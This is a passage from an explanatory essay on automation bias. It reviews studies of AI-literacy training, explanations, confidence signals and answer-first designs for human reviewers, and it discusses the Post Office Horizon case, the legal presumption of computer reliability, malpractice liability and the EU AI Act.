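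They did not know where the AI failed. None of the warnings told people to look carefully at images with a nearly even mix of cells. A hospital that knows its software does badly on portable X-rays could warn staff to check those images carefully, which they could do without rechecking everything. The experiments do not show how well such a specific warning would work, and it would protect people only against faults that someone had already found.

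### A 20-hour course for physicians

A longer course might achieve what a short warning can't. The trial that comes closest to testing this is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., *NEJM AI*, 2026). Its 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

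Each physician had 75 minutes to work through six written cases, with access to conventional reference materials and diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The other 22 received unaltered recommendations. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups did so.

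Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings they gave for and against each one, their final choice and the next steps they proposed.

| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
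|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the physicians' reasoning score on those cases was about 62% (2 × 73.3 − 84.9), 23 points below the other group's average. The same calculation gives about 62% for the top diagnosis. On this estimate, the physicians often reached a reasonable diagnosis despite the wrong advice, but much less often than colleagues with good advice.

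The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might also have scored 62% on the altered cases, or they might have scored only 40%. The result does show that 20 hours of this kind of training is not enough to make physicians reliable at catching a language model's errors.

In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. If so, the trial may not have measured anything specific to automation. A senior colleague or a faulty textbook might have misled physicians just as much, and the trial had no group that received the same errors from such a source. The experiment with Greek teachers did make that comparison, and a harsh mark kept most of its influence when teachers thought a colleague had given it. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat the whole 14-point gap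 as automation bias.

A hospital deciding whether to rely on physicians as a safeguard needs to know how many of the software's errors they will fail to catch. Whether a colleague could have misled them in the same way matters less for that decision. Software may also repeat the same error to every physician who uses it. The reason physicians miss errors becomes important when the hospital chooses a remedy. If they have a general difficulty rejecting plausible wrong information, a course about AI would not address it, but practice in looking for evidence against a diagnosis might.

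The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so the gap doesn't separate the harm done by wrong recommendations from the benefit of right ones. Another trial by the same team gives a rough idea of how large that benefit might be.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial, run from December 2024 to May 2025, that randomly gave physicians access to either a language model alongside conventional resources or conventional resources alone. All 58 physicians who finished had been trained in AI, including language models. Those with access to the model scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). The two groups took about the same time per case.

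If the cases in the two trials were about equally hard, even the physicians given wrong advice, who scored roughly 62%, did better than physicians with no AI. Much of the 14-point gap would then come from the help they didn't receive rather than harm from the errors. This is only a possibility, because the trials had different participants and the cases may have differed in difficulty. A third group, randomly assigned to work without AI, would have settled the question.

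The 2025 trial randomised access to the model and not the AI education, so it shows that these physicians benefited from the model but not that they needed the course to do so. The paper nevertheless presents the result as evidence that physicians need AI education. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar trial run in the United States in late 2023. Access to a model brought no improvement in that trial, according to HCPLive's *Using Language Models as Diagnosis Aid Doesn't Improve Physician Accuracy*. The course may explain the difference, but the trials also took place in different countries and at least a year apart, and the physicians in Pakistan scored low without the model, which left them a lot to gain.

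The trained physicians did not make full use of the model either. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who had access to it. Trained physicians therefore accepted too much wrong advice in one trial and seem to have passed up much correct advice in the other. The same group has since tested a behavioural nudge on 72 physicians with AI training in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

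Medical students also had mixed results. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then a case to diagnose. The students ranked possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The weakest students gained most, but we would expect some of that by chance, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time.

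Afterwards, the students rated how much the AI had influenced them. Those whose accuracy had improved and those whose accuracy had worsened both gave higher ratings than those whose accuracy had not changed. They could apparently tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. All the students had attended the lecture, so this pilot, like the trials with physicians, can't show what effect the teaching had.

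### Whether training makes people reject good advice

A lesson that makes people suspicious of everything would reduce commission errors and could still lower overall accuracy. The hypothetical reviewer from earlier keeps 95% of right outputs and corrects 40% of wrong ones. Suppose a course raises the second figure to 50% but lowers the first to 93%. The course then improves overall accuracy only if

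(1−r) × 0.10 > r × 0.02

or when the system is right less than about 83% of the time. With a 90% accurate system, the reviewed accuracy falls from 89.5% to 88.7%. If a fault cuts the system's accuracy to 50%, the trained reviewer gets 71.5% of cases right, compared with 67.5% for the untrained one. Training of this kind works like insurance, with a small cost in normal times and a benefit when the system breaks down. It is easy to defend if missed errors do much more harm than rejected good outputs, and harder to defend otherwise.

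The experiments only partly show how much people lose by rejecting good advice after training or a warning. In He and colleagues' study, people took less good advice after the exercises. The drop was clearest among those who saw the AI's failures first, whose relative AI reliance fell from 0.43 to 0.29. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, by contrast, the groups did equally well on images the AI classified correctly. But most of those images were so easy that people hardly needed the AI, so rejecting its advice could do little harm.

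One kind of image in their third experiment provides a slightly better test. People without the AI got 13% of these wrong, so its correct advice could help. With the AI, warned participants got 5% wrong and unwarned participants 3%, so those who were warned kept most of the benefit. Skitka's report gives no results for how the trained crews responded to correct prompts, and the trials with physicians had no untrained group, so neither shows whether the training made people reject good advice.

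### How long the effects last

Almost all the evidence comes from people tested within hours of the lesson. Sessions in Vicente and Matute's online experiments took less than 15 minutes, and the longest test in the spacecraft experiments lasted two hours. Students who had seen an early failure checked more thoroughly throughout, calling up 97% of the relevant readings compared with 92% for the others. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure, then partly recovered over about the next ten correct diagnoses.

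A reviewer in a hospital may see thousands of correct outputs between failures. The two-hour results do not show that caution would last that long. Parasuraman and Manzey describe a feedback loop in which each uneventful shift encourages people to check less, which suggests that caution would fade. A single course at the start of a job is therefore unlikely to be enough.

An employer could repeat the experience of failure by planting errors in ordinary work and removing them before they do harm. The pharmacist who checks 200 doses a day would find a real error about once every ten working days. If the employer planted one wrong dose in every 100, two would reach the pharmacist each day, and the pharmacist would find one of them if careful checks catch half. This would give the pharmacist regular practice and show the employer how many errors get through. It would also take time from real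 prescriptions. The planted errors would have to resemble the faults that worry the employer, because the spacecraft experiments suggest that experience of one kind of failure does not prepare people for another.

### Which kinds of literacy help

Experiencing a particular tool failing in a particular way has the best evidence for improving error detection, in tasks where people have the skill and information to check the tool. Learning about automation bias can also help people resist wrong prompts, but it has not helped them notice when a prompt is missing. General warnings have had inconsistent effects. Digital-literacy programmes are usually broad courses in AI literacy, and the benefit of such courses is unknown. People who rate their technical understanding of AI highly tend to be slightly more overconfident, so a course that mainly made students feel knowledgeable could do harm.

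To measure the effect of such a course, researchers would have to randomly assign reviewers to take it or not, then give both groups a mix of correct and corrupted outputs. Some reviewers in each group should judge the same cases without the system, so that researchers can tell whether a wrong answer came from the advice or from the difficulty of the case. The corrupted outputs should include kinds of errors the course did not cover.

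Such a trial would need more people than the existing ones. If the course had the effects assumed above, reviewers would correct 50% of wrong outputs instead of 40% and keep 93% of right outputs instead of 95%. To have an 80% chance of detecting each change, researchers would need about 385 judgments of wrong outputs and 2,200 of right ones in each group. About 130 reviewers per group could supply these by judging 20 cases each, three of them wrong. The trial would actually need more reviewers than that, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, 22 physicians saw three altered cases each, or 66 in all. The researchers would also have to retest the same reviewers after several months of ordinary work with the system, during which most of the outputs they saw would have been correct.

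## Whether explanations, confidence displays and forced first judgments help

Changes to the screen affect reviewers as they make each decision, whereas a course has to affect decisions they make months later. An institution can also introduce these changes for every reviewer at once. Designers have mostly tried showing the system's reasons, showing how likely the system is to be right, and making reviewers commit to an answer before they see the system's.

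### Explanations that persuade

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether seeing an AI's reasons helps people reject its answers when those reasons are bad. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law-school admission test. The researchers chose material on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so that copying it would gain little. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

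On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlights explaining that answer scored 88%. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on the other tasks either. For beer reviews and logic questions, they tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

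Highlights of this kind point readers to evidence for the AI's answer. If the AI wrongly calls a mostly negative review positive, it will highlight the one positive sentence, and a hurried reader may stop there and miss the complaints. Better highlights don't seem to solve this, since highlights a researcher picked by hand did not significantly improve accuracy.

Book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious errors taught participants to rely on the AI less. They also tried highlighting the case for the other answer whenever the AI was unsure. Participants then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they still had to work out the right answer, and their accuracy did not significantly improve.

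### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, attribute such results to the choice of task. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem, people have little reason to read it. In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The AI's explanation was the path it had taken, which went through a wall when its answer was wrong.

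| Change to the task | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Highlighting the path in an easy or medium maze | No clear change |
| Highlighting the path in a hard maze | Fell |
| Writing the path out as a list of directions | No clear change |
| Turning the path blue after it crossed a wall, in a hard maze | Fell to zero |
| Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent per right answer, in a hard maze | Fell |

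Tracing a highlighted line through a large maze is much quicker than solving the maze. In a small maze, it saves little time. Written directions contain the same information but take a lot of effort to follow in a maze of any size.

This fits the earlier rule that a check is worthwhile only if it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. An explanation can reduce the cost of a check or make it more likely to find an error. In the earlier example, a reviewer had reason to check a system only if they believed it was less than 95% reliable. Halving the cost of a check would raise that threshold to 97.5%. The larger payment increases the loss from an uncaught error.

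Only 15 people saw the path turn blue, and each faced three wrong suggestions, so the true rate of over-reliance could still be several per cent. The mazes were also unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong answer came with visible proof that it was wrong. Few explanations in medicine or lending provide such proof. The heatmaps in the experiment on acute respiratory failure, for instance, did little to protect clinicians from a biased model.

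A chatbot's reasoning may help a doctor check its diagnosis, but it can also persuade the doctor to accept a wrong one. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, while others received a bare diagnosis from GPT-4, a list of five possible diagnoses or a step-by-step explanation. Radiologists given the step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those given the bare diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

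Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25% and 31% with the bare diagnosis. These figures give little support for Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists to recognise the model's errors. Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning probably came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason in steps raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%. Radiologists also seem to have followed its correct diagnoses somewhat more often. The advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, although it remained after another adjustment for the model's accuracy.

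The list of five did worse, with radiologists following its top diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time when that diagnosis was wrong. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop looking for a sixth. But GPT-4 did not make exactly the same mistakes in every format, so some of the difference may come from which cases it got wrong.

Users' trust is a poor guide to choosing an explanation format. In Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 clinicians diagnosed lung conditions with explanations in the form of decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. They trusted the AI most with highlighted text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Their accuracy averaged more than 95%, which left little room for any format to improve it.

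### Showing the evidence

An interface can also show reviewers the documents behind an answer. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people had eight claims to fact-check. For each claim, they saw a language model's verdict and a certainty score, and could open two source documents on the same page. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

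| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The explanations did not significantly affect how often people used the verdicts, but people who were given explanations were less likely to open all the evidence. A summary of the evidence can evidently take the place of reading it, which is a problem if the summary is wrong.

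Warren and colleagues argue that access to the documents enabled people to evaluate the AI successfully, and participants said they used the evidence more than anything else on the screen. But every group could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. People also still used more than a third of the AI's wrong verdicts.

The experiment gives better support for making the evidence easy to open. About two-thirds of participants opened every document, whereas only 10% to 28% of people clicked in earlier studies that linked to outside websites. The tasks differed, and a fact-checking exercise may encourage people to look things up, but making checking easier would produce the same pattern.

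### Judging before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing is meant to make people think, whether or not the explanation prompts them to. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and made mistakes when it failed to detect that ingredient in the photograph.

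The researchers tried three forcing designs. One made participants answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. The table gives results for picking the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
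| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on questions where the AI was right, which offset most of the benefit. At those rates, forcing would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 79% of the time. This estimate is rough because it depends on small differences between rounded averages.

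Answering first was one of the three designs, and the researchers found no significant differences between them. The experiment therefore supports interrupting people in some way, but provides less evidence on whether a recorded first answer is the best way to do it.

Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones, and people who liked and trusted the AI less did better when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between effectiveness and acceptability. However, average ratings of trust and preference did not differ significantly between the forcing and ordinary designs, and people who caught more errors had good reason to trust the AI less. People may therefore dislike the forcing designs less than the correlation suggests.

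People with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, benefited more from forcing on the full task of choosing both ingredients. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their success rate from 2% to 11%. The rise for people with a low need for cognition, from 3% to 6%, was not statistically significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove. Forcing may get nearly everyone to look at the plate, while success at the harder task of choosing a replacement still depends on how much thought they are willing to give it.

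### Why answering first doesn't always help

In the heart-sound trial, there was no sign that answering first protected people when the AI failed completely. It probably matters that a heart sound can't be confirmed as quickly as an ingredient in the meal task. Someone who has noticed rice on the plate can see that it is missing from the AI's list of ingredients and look again to make sure.

Reviewers who answer before seeing the system's answer form their own view, but they still have reason to switch if they believe the system is more reliable than they are. Answering first can therefore help people who would not otherwise have looked at the evidence. It does much less for people who have looked and still consider the system more reliable.

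Forcing a first judgment can also make good advice less useful if people become attached to their first answer. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software whose suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders directly in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy US clinicians worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs. Some saw the AI's analysis first, while others gave their own answers before consulting it.

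| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 75% |
| Clinicians who answered before consulting the AI | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

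The trial does not show that seeing the AI's output first is safe. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored well above unaided clinicians, so encouraging clinicians to judge independently could do little to improve their scores. A hospital worried about a faulty update would need to run the same comparison with corrupted AI output.

The AI also copied the clinicians. Those who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI worked first. The researchers had told it to disregard the clinician's answers when forming its own view. A clinician could easily mistake these repeated diagnoses for an independent second opinion. An interface could avoid this by withholding the clinician's answer from the AI until it has replied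 to the case.

### Confidence signals

If a confidence signal is accurate, reviewers can use it to concentrate on the doubtful outputs and accept most of the others, instead of questioning every output.

The simplest signal is the system's own estimate of its confidence, but that estimate has to be kept accurate. Bansal and colleagues found that their model's raw confidence scores for the reviews matched its accuracy poorly, and corrected them using past examples. Such a correction can stop working when new cases no longer resemble the old ones, which is also when the system is likely to start failing.

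People respond to confidence scores even when the scores are uninformative. Warren and colleagues balanced their claims so that the certainty shown was unrelated to whether the verdict was correct, yet participants used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts, compared with 47% of the low-certainty ones.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a signal from outside the system. As in Qazi and colleagues' earlier trial, physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. This time the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors for all 72 physicians. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light.

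The colour-coded rating showed the average confidence of three language models in the recommendation. According to the trial's registration, it would be red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher, and green only at 100%. Physicians who saw these ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

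This trial is among the better evidence for any remedy, because the researchers randomly assigned practising doctors and planted serious errors. But the interval is wide and includes effects too small to matter much. The treatment group received both cues together, so the trial can't show whether the light, the general accuracy figure or the combination helped.

The signal is also automated, so it helps only if it doesn't fail on the same cases as the system it rates. According to the registration, the three rating models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 also generates the recommendations. Planted errors may be an easy test for such a panel, because GPT-5.1 may well detect a flaw that researchers inserted into its answer but is less likely to detect a mistake of its own. The other two models could make the same mistake if they were trained on similar data.

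A warning light can discourage reviewers from checking outputs that are wrong. Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases, and the light turns red for 80% of its wrong outputs and 10% of its right ones. About 47% of the outputs marked red are then wrong, compared with 2.4% of the rest, so a reviewer can sensibly spend most of their effort on those marked red. Now suppose a fault makes half of the outputs wrong and the rating models share the system's blind spot, so that only 10% of wrong outputs turn red. Half of the unmarked outputs are now wrong, but the reviewer still expects about one error in 40 and sees little reason to check them.

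A signal that draws on different information is less exposed to this. For example, software could compare a diagnosis with a later laboratory result.

### What each aid asks of the reviewer

Some of these aids, such as heatmaps, still depend on knowledge that literacy courses try to teach. Users also need to read source documents critically. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics in a document as a sign that they could trust it. A digital literacy course could plausibly help people read such documents more critically.

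Making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer mostly requires domain expertise. A reviewer who can't read a scan gains little by guessing first, and knowing how a neural network works won't improve the guess.

Other aids replace part of what the reviewer would need to know. A path that turns blue at a wall makes the error obvious to anyone. With a traffic light, doctors don't need to know where a language model tends to fail, though they still need medical knowledge to find the right diagnosis once the light turns red. All the physicians in the traffic-light trial had training in AI, and the registered plan required at least ten hours of it. The trial therefore shows what such cues can add to training, but not whether they would work as well without it.

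When reviewers rely on a coloured light instead of their own knowledge, the knowledge of whoever sets the colours also becomes more important. That person has to know how the system fails and keep testing whether the light still detects those failures. If they miss a fault, every reviewer who follows the light may miss it too.

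## How blame, authority and law shape the reviewer's choice

A reviewer who finds an error may have no power to correct it, or may have the power but expect trouble for using it. The law affects reviewers in both positions because it determines who must prove that a system failed and who pays for the harm.

### The Post Office Horizon case

The UK Post Office began installing the accounting software Horizon in its branches in 1999. Horizon is conventional software that follows fixed rules, not AI. It recorded each branch's transactions and worked out how much cash and stock the branch should hold. When a fault made that figure too high, money seemed to be missing.

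The Post Office held subpostmasters, the self-employed managers who ran most of its branches, responsible for shortfalls. BCS (2025), the professional body for computing, reports that more than 900 subpostmasters faced wrongful prosecution between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office brought most of these cases itself. BBC News' *All Post Office Horizon victims entitled to free legal advice* reports that compensation schemes had paid more than £1.2 billion to over 9,000 claimants by October 2025. Claimants outnumbered the people prosecuted by about ten to one, so most claimants had never faced trial. Many had covered false shortfalls with their own money.

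In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and that staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, could change a branch's accounts without the manager knowing. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose evidence of its problems to defendants. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024.

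Several groups of people could have questioned Horizon's figures.

| Who | What they knew or could find out | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Subpostmasters | They had not taken the money | They could not see the software's fault records |
| Post Office investigators and prosecutors | They could ask Fujitsu about faults | They treated a shortfall as a sign of dishonesty, and admitting faults would have cast doubt on earlier convictions |
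| Fujitsu engineers | They knew of particular bugs | They did not decide whom to prosecute |
| Judges and juries | They could reject the figures | They saw only the evidence the two sides brought, and the law presumed that the computer had worked |

Many subpostmasters saw that the figures were wrong and repeatedly told the Post Office's helpline, but they could not correct the accounts, and the people who could had less reason to check them.

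Horizon is therefore not a clear example of automation bias, because some Post Office staff may sincerely have believed the software while others may have known of the faults and protected the organisation. A public inquiry sat for 226 days and heard 298 witnesses, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report*. The inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) lists what senior executives at both companies knew, and when, among the questions the inquiry examined. But the first volume of its final report deals with compensation and the human impact, and in July 2026 it was still the latest volume on the inquiry's website.

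Even an honest belief that Horizon was reliable would not have justified trusting a particular shortfall. Suppose a system produces monthly accounts for 10,000 branches and creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000. It then produces 12 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest managers cause 24 real ones, a third of the shortfalls that reach an investigator are false. An investigator who trusts a shortfall because the software is almost never wrong is using the error rate for all accounts instead of the rate among accounts that show a shortfall.

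### The presumption that a computer was working

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums this up as "the computer is always right", unless shown otherwise.

The rule used to be almost the opposite. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who relied on a computer's record had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. The present presumption has applied since 2000, so it covered most of the Horizon prosecutions.

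In law, a defendant only has to show that the software may have malfunctioned to overcome the presumption, and the prosecution must then prove that it worked. But the organisation that runs the software usually holds the evidence of a malfunction. At Seema Misra's trial in 2010, the defence expert suggested ways in which Horizon could have gone wrong, but he lacked the records to show that any of them had affected her branch. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction 11 years later in *Hamilton*.

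Under the presumption, the court starts with a high estimate of the system's reliability and relies on the person with the least access to evidence to lower it. If the organisation that owns the software doesn't look for faults, or doesn't disclose them, the estimate stays high.

There is a practical case for some presumption that computers work properly. The Ministry points out that prosecutions for fraud, sexual offences and driving offences now depend heavily on computer evidence. If prosecutors had to prove that every phone and server had worked, many sound cases could stall over faults that nobody seriously suspected. The Ministry therefore proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding what a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It also put breathalyser readouts in the second group, although a breathalyser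 calculates its result, so the boundary seems to reflect convenience as well as principle.

A court could keep the presumption for undisputed records but require whoever controls the software to hand over its fault records when the other side disputes a figure. That rule would have put little burden on the Post Office and given Misra's expert much of what he needed. It would help less with AI, because a model can become less accurate over time and its logs may show no fault. The side disputing the figure would also need recent tests of the model's accuracy on similar cases.

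Reform has been slow. Members of the House of Lords tried to change the presumption through a data bill, and one called the Ministry's consultation a "backward step", according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. The consultation closed in April 2025. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) describes a later amendment that would set conditions for admitting computer evidence. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Beamish, a campaigner for the subpostmasters, complaining in March 2026 that the government had put the issue in the "too hard to deal with" category. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that a minister, Lord Stockwood, has said work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion". The presumption still stood at the time of the March debate, more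 than six years after the High Court's findings about Horizon.

### Blame for overruling an AI

Subpostmasters had no authority to correct Horizon. Doctors usually have the authority to overrule an AI, but they may fear that a court will hold the decision against them.

Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (November 2026) reported on research that tested this with mock jurors. The main study, by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, had appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits against a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over missed lung cancer in a patient who had died.

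The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In the other four, an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned the AI's error rates. The table shows the results for the brain bleed.

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
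| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the cancer case, 79% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the tumour. Participants who knew how often the AI was wrong were less likely to blame a radiologist who had disagreed with it.

Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". The effect of the error rates fits that explanation, but jurors could also have a sensible reason to blame the radiologist more. A doctor who dismisses a correct warning has had an extra chance to find the bleed, and jurors might also assign more blame if the warning had come from a colleague. The study did not test warnings from colleagues, so it can't show how much of the extra blame is specific to AI.

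The participants also did not hear witnesses or discuss the case, as a real jury would. Bettelheim notes that there are few legal precedents. The results show how ordinary people react to a short description, which is some guide to what a doctor's lawyer would worry about.

In both lawsuits, the patient really was ill. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm spares the patient further tests, but nobody sues over that, so courts see only the overrides that went wrong. A cautious radiologist may therefore order another scan whenever the AI flags something, which is the "defensive medicine" that Bernstein expects.

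Such a fear could sharply reduce the share of errors a reviewer catches. If wrongly overriding an output is as bad as wrongly accepting one, the hypothetical reviewer from earlier catches 19% of a 90% accurate system's errors. If the reviewer expects twice as much blame for a wrong override, they demand evidence twice as strong before overriding, 18 to one instead of nine to one, and catch only about 8%.

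### Harm after following the AI

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) examined a case that the mock-jury study left out, in which a patient is harmed because her doctor followed an AI's advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, they gave 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, her doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her in every version.

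Participants imagined that she had sued and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The German physicians took the role of a medical expert because German courts rely on court-appointed experts, while in the United States a lay jury usually decides.

When the AI advised the standard dose, a doctor who rejected the advice also departed from normal practice. Comparing doctors who accepted that advice with those who rejected it would mix the effect of rejecting the AI with the effect of departing from normal practice, so the table groups the published averages by the dose the patient received.

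| Raters | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

US adults rated a doctor 0.42 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended the treatment the doctor gave, whether the dose was standard or non-standard. The treatment and its result were the same with or without the AI's agreement. That agreement clearly raised German physicians' ratings only when the dose was non-standard, and German adults' ratings only when it was standard.

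These effects are modest, and every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so people generally considered the doctor's decision reasonable. The study also collected ratings rather than verdicts, and its one story about chemotherapy may not represent other kinds of medicine. But the US result matches the pattern found in an earlier study, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which used the same four situations with 2,000 US adults.

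Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. This is good news for hospitals whose doctors reject useful advice, but less so where doctors are supposed to catch the AI's mistakes, because following the AI appears to offer some legal protection even when the patient is harmed.

Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry insurance and disclose their products' limitations. A shield would make it less risky for doctors to follow an AI, but it could also give them less reason to check its output, because they would not be liable for mistakes they missed.

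A narrower rule could protect doctors who had examined the evidence and recorded their reasons, whether they then followed the AI or overruled it. Bernstein's group found that double-checking an AI's results could reduce doctors' malpractice risk, which is some evidence that jurors would accept such a rule, but doctors would still need time to check.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act tries to ensure in advance that reviewers are competent, instead of assigning blame afterwards. It divides this work between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in education, credit scoring or criminal proceedings, or as safety components of certain products.

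| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | When it applies |
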